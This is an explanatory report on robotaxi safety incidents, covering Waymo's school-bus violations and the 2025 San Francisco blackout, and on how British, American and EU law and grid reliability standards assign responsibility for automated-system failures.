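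Waymo has accepted temporary limits in other recalls. In a May 2026 recall, it restricted where and when its cars could drive while it developed a remedy for software that could let them drive onto flooded roads (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). A month later, it restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

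Under the district's demand, Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours. As less disruptive alternatives, Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using the tracking apps to avoid school buses. Once the violations continued after the update, it would have been hard to justify refusing the full pause without adopting any such measure. Koopman also proposes a points system, like the one for human drivers' licences, that would force a fleet to stop operating after repeated violations.

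### Are human drivers worse?

Waymo has said it is confident that it performs better than human drivers around school buses, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). Human drivers set a low standard. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

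Waymo's 24 violations came in roughly half a school year. At that rate, its violations over a full year would make up about 0.7 per cent of the city's total. Its share of the driving was much smaller. Waymo's cars drove 21.1 million miles in Austin up to June 2026, over more than a year. At the American average, people in a city of about a million drive roughly 10 billion miles a year. On these figures, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses at least three times as often per mile as other drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse.

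Both estimates are crude, because robotaxis may spend more time on streets with school buses than the average car does. Waymo could also argue that what matters is whether its cars hit children. Its recall report states that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which is an advantage over a distracted human driver. However, a sensor cannot detect a child hidden behind the bus, which is one reason the law requires drivers to stop.

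Fines also seem to work better on people than on Waymo. According to Koopman, about 2 per cent of human drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because its software drives many cars and encounters far more buses than any one person does.

### Did the repair work?

Judging by the Austin figures from the following weeks, the update may have helped but did not solve the problem. The district counted five more violations between 20 November and mid-January. Holidays left only about five or six weeks of school in that period, and the earlier rate would have produced about eight violations in that time. Even at that rate, there would be about a 20% chance of five or fewer.

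NHTSA opened its second inquiry on 6 November 2026 without having reached a conclusion. The inquiry is a "recall query", which examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

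Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's total is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether "most" means six incidents out of ten or 60 out of 100. Austin's published figures alone do not show that majority, because 14 of the district's 24 violations up to mid-January had happened by 5 November. NHTSA must have counted incidents from other places or later months, or left out some of Austin's early ones.

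The cars did not necessarily get worse after the fix, either, even though most of the violations happened then. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each car.

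Waymo replied to the new inquiry that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If that is accurate, the lack of citations is unlikely to be luck, because schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and the start of the inquiry, and even one violation every two weeks would have produced about ten. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and someone to issue it, so violations may have gone uncited. Waymo's statement also implies that citations continued for months after the November 2025 fix. That remedy may therefore have been inadequate, although the cars may well behave properly now.

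### What would prove a repair

Waymo and the school district tested the cars together for four hours in early December 2025. The district supplied a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. According to the district's transport director, there were two or three more violations after the test.

Testing in a parking lot is a reasonable way to find out whether the cars recognise different models of bus. It is less likely to reproduce a fault that depends on the software determining that the car is in the bus's way, and it may not involve remote assistance.

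A better test would first reproduce the old software's failures. Engineers could replay the sensor data from each recorded violation in simulation. If the old version waits properly in the replay, the simulation lacks whatever triggered the fault, and a pass by the new version doesn't show that the fault is fixed. If the old version drives on and the new one waits, the update has corrected that case.

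The engineers should then vary the situation. The car could approach from a side street, as in Atlanta, or from the opposite direction, as in Austin. Other cars could pass the bus first, and the bus could stay much longer than usual while a student in a wheelchair boards. Some tests should include a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer, to check whether the car still waits when the stop arm is plainly out.

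The last stage is to count failures on the road. If the old software illegally passed a stopped bus in one out of 200 encounters, about 600 encounters without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new version is better. About 6,000 without a failure would show that it is at least ten times better. The count should use footage from the buses' cameras as well as Waymo's records, because software that does not recognise a stop arm may not record that it has passed one.

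Waymo would have to repeat the simulated tests before each new release, because a change elsewhere in the software caused the original fault. NHTSA's request covers much of the evidence needed to check this work, including the software version in each incident, Waymo's test results and the measures it uses to judge them. Waymo could face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if its answer is incomplete.

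### Investigating before anyone is hurt

The NTSB is best known for investigating fatal accidents, and some of Waymo's supporters questioned why it would investigate incidents that had injured nobody. Koopman argues that an investigation can do the most good when nobody has been hurt. Waymo can find and correct its own mistake without telling anyone else how it happened, but the NTSB's report will be public and can make separate recommendations to carmakers, fleet operators and regulators before the same mistake occurs in another company's cars.

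A reader of Koopman's article replied that people break traffic laws every day, and that robotaxis that save many lives overall may be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare situations. That is a good argument against banning robotaxis but a weak one against investigating them, because an investigation does not require Waymo to withdraw its cars, and correcting a rare fault increases the overall benefit. Incidents without injuries also provide useful evidence, because they are more common and investigators can compare several videos of the same behaviour.

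Koopman expected the Board's final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation in January 2026, and Waymo will have replaced the software several times by then. The Board's recommendations are also not binding. Koopman lists six earlier recommendations on vehicle safety for which the Board judged the response from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable.

Investigators also depend on someone noticing the incidents. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to the cameras on its buses, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a robotaxi pass a stopped bus. A city without bus cameras could have just as many violations and record almost none of them.

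## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Many Waymo cars waited minutes for remote assistants to answer their requests for help.

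Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) states that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The city's account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The two filings give this sequence of events.

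| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote assistance rise far above their usual level. |
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo delays by 40 minutes. |
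| 5:32 | Dispatchers send crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo blocks one of them. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak. |

Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or drive back to a depot through the same dark junctions. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

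### How the backlog formed

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go, then waits until a person is free to reply. This moves the car from "acts alone" to "acts after approval" on the ladder of autonomy. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks during its early deployment and was refining them "to match our current scale".

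About 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) state that the assistants work as a shared pool in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and that they normally reply in seconds. Waymo sets staffing levels using forecasts for each city and time of day.

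An illustrative example shows how such a pool becomes overloaded. If each of 70 assistants needs 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 a minute. They keep up when 130 arrive. When 300 arrive, the backlog at first grows by 160 a minute. It then grows more slowly, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. If Q of the 829 cars are waiting, the backlog levels off when

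300 × (829 − Q)/829 = 140

This gives a Q of about 440. More than half the cars would be standing still at any moment, each for about three minutes.

Waits in a queue like this stay short until requests exceed what the staff can handle, so long delays can start with little warning. That may be why Waymo's cars had few problems with dark signals for the first five hours. The surge began at about sunset, so darkness may have led the cars to send more requests, but Waymo has not said so.

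The actual volume of requests was probably much lower than in the example. Spread over the six hours before Waymo suspended service, 7,000 crossings come to about 20 a minute. Seventy staff, each answering one request every 30 seconds, could have handled that even if the cars had sent a request at every signal. But the requests may have come in sharp bursts, the answers may have taken far longer than usual, or few of the staff may have been free. Waymo's filing includes neither the number of requests nor the time staff took to answer them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company mainly needed more staff or fewer requests from its cars.

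### Why tests of single cars would miss this

It was sensible for any one car to send a request and wait for a reply, because a few seconds of delay is much less serious than a collision at a junction without working traffic lights. A car tested alone would pass, because it would stop, send its request, get a quick reply and drive on. Ten cars tested together would probably pass too, since ten requests are too few to form a long queue.

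Normal service would not reveal the problem either. Suppose each of the 829 cars has a 1 per cent chance of needing help in any minute, independently of the others. Together they would send about eight requests a minute on average, and very rarely more than 20. A power cut removes that independence because it puts hundreds of cars in the same situation at once. The cars also run the same software and depend on the same staff, so this was a common-cause failure, even though every car did what its designers intended.

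According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult when staff answer requests one car at a time, because the second car in a line still cannot move if it gets permission to go before the first.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. He is right that the company could have reacted sooner. But the rule that made the cars wait was part of their software, and it became dangerous only when combined with the number of cars and staff. Engineers could look for such combinations by simulating the whole fleet in a blackout, with remote assistance slow or unavailable, and counting how many cars block a lane after ten minutes.

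### Delays to emergency services

Fire department dispatch records show three incidents. At the substation, the first crew had to move a Waymo to make room for other fire engines. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to Natoma Street. A third car blocked Grant Avenue and held up an additional crew on its way to a fire that another crew had already reached. Dispatchers had messaged driverless-car companies at 5:32 p.m. and again at 5:37 to avoid the area. The city did not say in its filing whether any of these delays harmed anyone.

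The incident at the substation happened more than two and a half hours before Waymo says requests surged, so the backlog cannot have caused it. The car there may have stopped for an ordinary reason, such as congestion or the emergency itself.

City dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls, one of which lasted 53 minutes, took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the city says most of that was time on hold. Waymo was slowest to answer when its fleet was in trouble and the hotline was most needed. The city's own emergency line was receiving about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, nearly all of them unrelated to robotaxis.

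The wider effect on traffic is less certain. The transport agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of these, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes it missed many more incidents because staff were too busy to record them. It also acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut in its records.

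At a utilities commission conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders but declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The 829 cars averaged about two such stops each, but the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

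More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. This percentage is a poor measure of the disruption, because it counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one, and Waymo has not released the durations. A Waymo spokesman told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The city counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved stopped cars.

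### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two technical changes to reduce the backlog. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond earlier. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to cross more dark signals without sending a request.

Reducing requests works faster than hiring. In the example above, Waymo would need 150 assistants to answer 300 requests a minute, but the existing 70 could cope if the cars asked less than half as often. More cars would then cross without an assistant checking first. The added risk depends on how often an assistant would have told the car to wait, and Waymo did not give Senator Edward J. Markey that figure when he asked for it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, states that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often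 their remote staff step in.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the "communication gaps". It had trained more hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency. But its representatives could not say how many people it had added for emergencies and would not commit to feeding the cars' software the city's messages about areas to avoid. City officials complained that firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance".

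### Preparing for an earthquake

The December changes help with dark signals, but after an earthquake cars could need help for many other reasons, such as rubble, broken roads and crowds. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman said in Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). He and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure they can handle large-scale failures.

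Fleet size is a sensible trigger because the harm can grow faster than the fleet. If staff can handle 140 requests a minute, a fleet that sends 120 has almost no backlog, but one twice as large sends 240 and falls behind by 100 every minute. Waymo could add staff as it grows, but an outsider would need to see how they cope under emergency conditions to know whether it had added enough.

Extra remote staff would not help if the cars could not connect to them. Axios reported that the December power cut also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo attributes its delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars pull over when they cannot reach remote staff in time. The office's report points out that this assumes a car can get off the road without guidance, which may be hardest when traffic has stopped around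 it.

Electric robotaxis need power as well as a network connection. If a blackout disables the depots, the fleet loses its chargers and the places where staff normally store the cars. A convincing test would therefore combine unlit traffic lights, a failed phone network and depots without power, and check whether the cars can still clear a route for fire engines.

San Francisco asked the state to require each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies on it, and test it with them in discussion exercises and, where a city asks, on the road. The city also wants data on where and for how long cars stop, which Waymo treats as confidential. The city argues that gas fires and blocked evacuation routes after an earthquake are foreseeable, so companies should plan for them.

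### California's inquiry and new rules

San Francisco has little authority over robotaxis because state agencies regulate them. The utilities commission, which licenses passenger services, asked the companies in January 2026 how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo replied that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking.

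The inquiry produced useful figures, but by September it had led to no new rule on mass stoppages. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports, vehicles without driver controls and the disclosure of operating domains. It omits disaster planning, which San Francisco had wanted the commission to take up early. The commissioners could vote on the proposal from 8 October, and the wider proceeding remained open.

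The DMV, which issues driverless permits, went further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on 28 April that require companies to:

- answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds;
- direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order from local officials;
- report cars that become immobilised;
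- meet standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff;
- prepare a structured safety case covering the vehicles, the software and the operations.

The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. Some of the emergency rules carry out a 2024 state law, so the blackout was not the only reason for them. The DMV is phasing in some provisions.

Answering within 30 seconds would have spared a dispatcher 53 minutes on the phone, but it might not have helped the ambulance. City staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would arrive. The two-minute rule has a similar gap, because a car may still be stuck in traffic even if the company directs it to leave at once. SB 1246, a bill in the state legislature, would set standards for remote operators and for technicians who attend incidents in person.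 It was awaiting a vote in the Assembly in August, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), an article by a lobbyist for California's cities, which support the bill.

### The federal letter on emergency scenes

Similar problems elsewhere led the federal regulator to act. On 1 March 2026, for example, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

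The letter calls this a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It also rejects the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". That rejection is fair for a large fleet. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so even if they came across an emergency scene only once in 10,000 miles, they would encounter over 400 a week.

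In its letter, NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would arrange meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. The letter doesn't require a fix by then, although the headline of The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* gives the end of July as the deadline. The letter also doesn't name any company, but The Next Web thinks the details point to Waymo.

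The letter did not require companies to reply in writing or publish their plans, so the public had no commitments to check their later performance against. NHTSA had been much tougher when it asked about school buses, demanding documents and threatening daily fines. In the July letter, NHTSA warns that it will use its enforcement powers against developers that fail to address serious safety concerns, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that it was unclear how the agency would punish them. Human drivers, by contrast, can face fines or jail for obstructing an emergency crew.

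Better recognition of emergency scenes would prevent only some of these obstructions, because a car with a flat battery cannot make way for an ambulance. Four days before the letter, dozens of Waymos stalled in San Francisco in the gridlock after the Fourth of July fireworks, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

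## Who answers for an error under British, American and European law

When a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance, police have no driver to fine. Britain has passed a law requiring a responsible company to be named before the car goes on the road, although most of that law is not yet in force. The United States mostly settles responsibility for cars afterwards, through recalls and lawsuits, and penalises companies that break grid reliability standards. The European Union's rules for AI itself apply directly to some control-room software but only indirectly to most vehicles.

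### The careful and competent driver

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if equipment controls it without anyone watching the road in order to step in immediately. The vehicle must also drive safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government judges this for particular places and conditions, so every authorisation comes with an operating domain.

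A statement of safety principles will guide the decision on what counts as safe. Parliament required the principles to aim for safer British roads overall and for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than average human driving.

The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026 with a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics have called the standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher one or found a way to measure it.

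The draft describes careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash rates. Its five themes are vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. Further principles cover staying within the limits of the authorisation and designing for the country where the car will drive.

A car with an excellent crash record can still fail a test of behaviour. Waymo's cars injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers did, yet they repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which a careful and competent driver would not do. But examiners can test only the behaviours they have thought of. The government assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as them. Testing that assumption requires statistics from real roads, and the Act requires the government to publish a yearly assessment of the cars' performance.

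### The company, the operator and the occupant

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. This will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and keep the vehicle up to the legal standard for as long as the authorisation lasts.

If the car does something that would lead to a conviction or a penalty charge for a human driver, it is a "traffic infraction". The government can then fine the company, order it to prevent a repeat, or make it compensate road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". San Francisco's blocked bus passengers might have qualified for compensation under such a rule.

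A single infraction is also enough for the government to suspend or change an authorisation without the company's consent. If Austin had been a British city with the Act fully in force, the government could have responded to the first confirmed violation by barring Waymo's cars from driving during school hours, though it might not have done so. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a Department for Transport call for evidence, suggests that the regulator would weigh how serious an incident was, what caused it and whether it had happened before.

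Cars that need no responsible occupant must also have a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during a journey. The operator and the self-driving entity may be the same company. If they are different companies, the self-driving entity escapes these orders and fines when the operator's failure "wholly caused" the infraction. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin would be a hard case, because the assistant made a mistake but the software was designed to let one wrong answer send the car past the bus. The Department for Transport holds that remote advice should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the car drives.

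Some authorised cars will need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for how it drives. The car may issue a "transition demand", which requires the person to take control by a deadline. The immunity generally ends after the deadline, although the car must still respond safely if the person doesn't take control. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, and can lose the immunity by tampering with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions.

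The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver whom Arizona prosecuted after the Uber crash. Her job was to watch the road and intervene, so by the British definition the car was not travelling autonomously. The Act gives much less protection to people whose job is to keep watching than to those who have been told they may stop.

### Withheld information and incident inspectors

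The Act makes it an offence for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to leave out safety information it had a duty to provide. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. A named individual responsible for the information can also be guilty, as can a senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it.

The maximum sentence rises to 14 years in prison if somebody later dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned about. Cruise's incomplete reports would not have met this narrow condition by themselves, because the woman in San Francisco was already injured when Cruise left out the dragging. The more serious offence could have applied if another Cruise car had then dragged a second pedestrian.

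Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes, without deciding who was to blame. They can investigate any incident that could have caused harm, even if nobody was hurt. They can demand documents, enter premises and require the police to let them interview a witness first. Their reports may include findings from which readers can infer blame, but may not give an opinion on it. The Department for Transport plans to stop the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence, so that people can speak to inspectors without helping the regulator build a case against their employer. The inspectors' recommendations, like those of the NTSB, will not be binding.

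### What is in force in Britain

Most of this is still on paper. The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, gives the following position.

| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Wider offence of tampering with a vehicle, which now covers self-driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Fines for breaking the conditions of a permit | Not in force |
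| Authorised vehicles, the companies responsible for them and licensed operators | Not in force |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge | Not in force |
| Offences for false or withheld safety information | Not in force |
| Incident inspectors | Not in force |

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects them to reach Parliament in 2027.

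The permits allow companies to carry passengers without following the ordinary taxi and private hire rules. For a taxi-like service, the government needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. An authority that does not answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, counts as having agreed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for moving the power to issue permits in London from central government to Transport for London. The committee found in October that Transport for London had given no date for publishing its guidance on consent.

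The British developer Wayve and Uber launched London's first paid rides in self-driving cars on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car, as Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. The rides did not use a permit, and no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London at the time.

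### American self-certification and the Cybercab

No American agency approves a car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can then test it, question the certification or order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but do not include a driving test, so a car can meet them all and still fail to recognise a school bus.

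Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, shows the limits of this approach. Some standards assume a car has a human driver with controls. Tesla still certified that the Cybercab complies, and began letting passengers book rides. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind that certification, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. The agency wants to know whether Tesla decided some requirements do not apply to a car without a driver.

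A company whose car does not comply needs an exemption, and exemptions are limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2022 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also certified that its vehicle, which has no human controls, complied. NHTSA questioned the decision, and after about two years of deadlock Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. If Tesla's reading is accepted, Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes while Zoox remains under the limit.

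Tesla can reasonably argue that a rule about the position of a brake pedal makes little sense in a car that nobody drives. NHTSA is already rewriting such rules, but it says the existing standards apply until it has finished. The audit will mostly cover equipment, so even a clean result would be little evidence of whether the Cybercab is a careful and competent driver.

NHTSA's power over defects works best when every product has the same faulty part. As Bauranov points out, an ignition switch that fails in one car is the same in every car from that production line, but a recall of one company's software does not oblige a competitor to look for the same behaviour in its own. The US aviation regulator can describe an unsafe condition and require each airline to show that it has dealt with the problem. NHTSA has no equivalent power, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

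### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, as a federal jury in Miami did on 1 August 2025. The case concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator as he reached for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

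The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs did not dispute that he had been careless. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for controlled-access motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and that the company's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

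That seems a fair basis for giving the company a share of the blame. A driver can misuse any product, but Tesla could have predicted this kind of misuse and prevented some of it with software. The figure of 33 per cent is harder to defend, because there is no formula for dividing blame between a driver who dropped a phone and a company that left out a restriction, and another jury might have chosen 10 or 50.

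Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The jury's percentages do not bind juries in other cases.

Under the British Act, McGee would have had no immunity, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road. The Act also has a section, not yet in force, that makes it an offence to promote a vehicle in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself safely and legally. That section would allow a prosecution over marketing such as Tesla's before anyone had crashed, whereas the American jury considered Tesla's marketing six years after a death.

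### Federal bills and the UN regulation

California now requires a safety case for driverless cars, but federal law did not as of the end of July 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill that a House subcommittee advanced in February, would require developers to prepare one. It would also raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 a year to 90,000, so a company could gain far more from the bill than it would spend on preparing the safety case. How much the requirement would improve safety depends on whether anyone outside the company examines the safety case and can reject it.

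According to Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026), the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress in July for compulsory safety management systems, national data-sharing and an end to the limits on deployment. A safety management system is a company's organised way of finding and controlling hazards, and Uber's self-driving division lacked one. Duffy also wanted a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. If federal law overrode California's rules before a federal safety-case requirement existed, the public would lose a protection without an equivalent replacement.

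A House committee has approved a transport bill with a framework for driverless commercial vehicles. Another proposal, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would apply nationwide California's deadlines for answering emergency hotlines and directing cars away from an area. Companies that miss the deadlines would face civil penalties. NHTSA has begun work with an industry standards group on a national performance standard for automated driving.

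The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving goes further. Countries that apply it would examine a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer would need a safety management system, a safety case and a programme for monitoring its cars in service. Approval authorities would also assess how well the manufacturer's simulations and track tests represent real driving. The draft's general standard is that automated cars drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.

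In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, so the regulation would not replace American self-certification. A company that sells cars both in the United States and in a country that applies the regulation would still have to prepare a safety case for that country, and American regulators could ask to see it.

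### Reliability standards and certified operators

On the North American grid, the law holds companies responsible and puts trained people in charge of immediate decisions. In the United States, NERC writes the mandatory standards and FERC approves them. Each company registers for the functions it performs, such as operating transmission lines or balancing supply and demand, and must meet the standards for those functions.

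One standard, PER-003, requires companies to staff their real-time control desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate, which involves passing an exam and keeping up their training. Software cannot hold a certificate, so a company that replaced these operators with AI would struggle to comply. Relays and automatic generation control can still act alone because they work within settings people have chosen.

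Another standard, TOP-001, requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by instructing others. A power plant must obey such an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The transmission operator must also assess the state of its network at least every 30 minutes. It must give its certified control room operators the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring tools, so the IT department needs their approval before switching off alarms for maintenance.

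Another standard, TOP-010, addresses the kind of alarm failure that occurred at FirstEnergy in 2003. It requires control rooms to have a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software has stopped working. A similar rule for AI assistants would require a warning when the assistant is using old data or has lost access to part of the outage database.

The registered company pays for a breach. American law allows penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light switched off two levels of protection while diagnosing faulty equipment, and the short circuit that followed caused a large blackout. The company paid $25 million. Individual operators do not face these fines, although NERC can withdraw their certificates for serious misconduct.

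Software vendors do not normally register with NERC, so they have no direct duties under its standards. If an assistant omits an outage, the regulator will pursue the utility, whose only claim against the vendor will usually be under their contract. Utilities therefore have a strong reason to test the software, but many lack enough access to the vendor's models to test it thoroughly.

### The EU AI Act

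The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. One of its high-risk categories covers systems intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating.

A "safety component" here is a system that directly protects the infrastructure, people or property, even though the infrastructure could run without it. A program that warns of dangerous overloads would probably qualify. A tool that only sorts maintenance requests may not, partly because the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. An assistant like Genie falls near this boundary because sorting requests seems preparatory, but a missing request can lead an engineer to approve an unsafe plan. The supplier first judges which category its system belongs in,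 and it has a commercial interest in choosing the one with lighter regulation.

A high-risk system needs risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a design that lets people oversee it. The supplier must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must, among other duties, assign competent staff to supervise it and keep the logs for at least six months. In most cases the supplier of a grid system can assess compliance itself. If the AI causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days of learning of it. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

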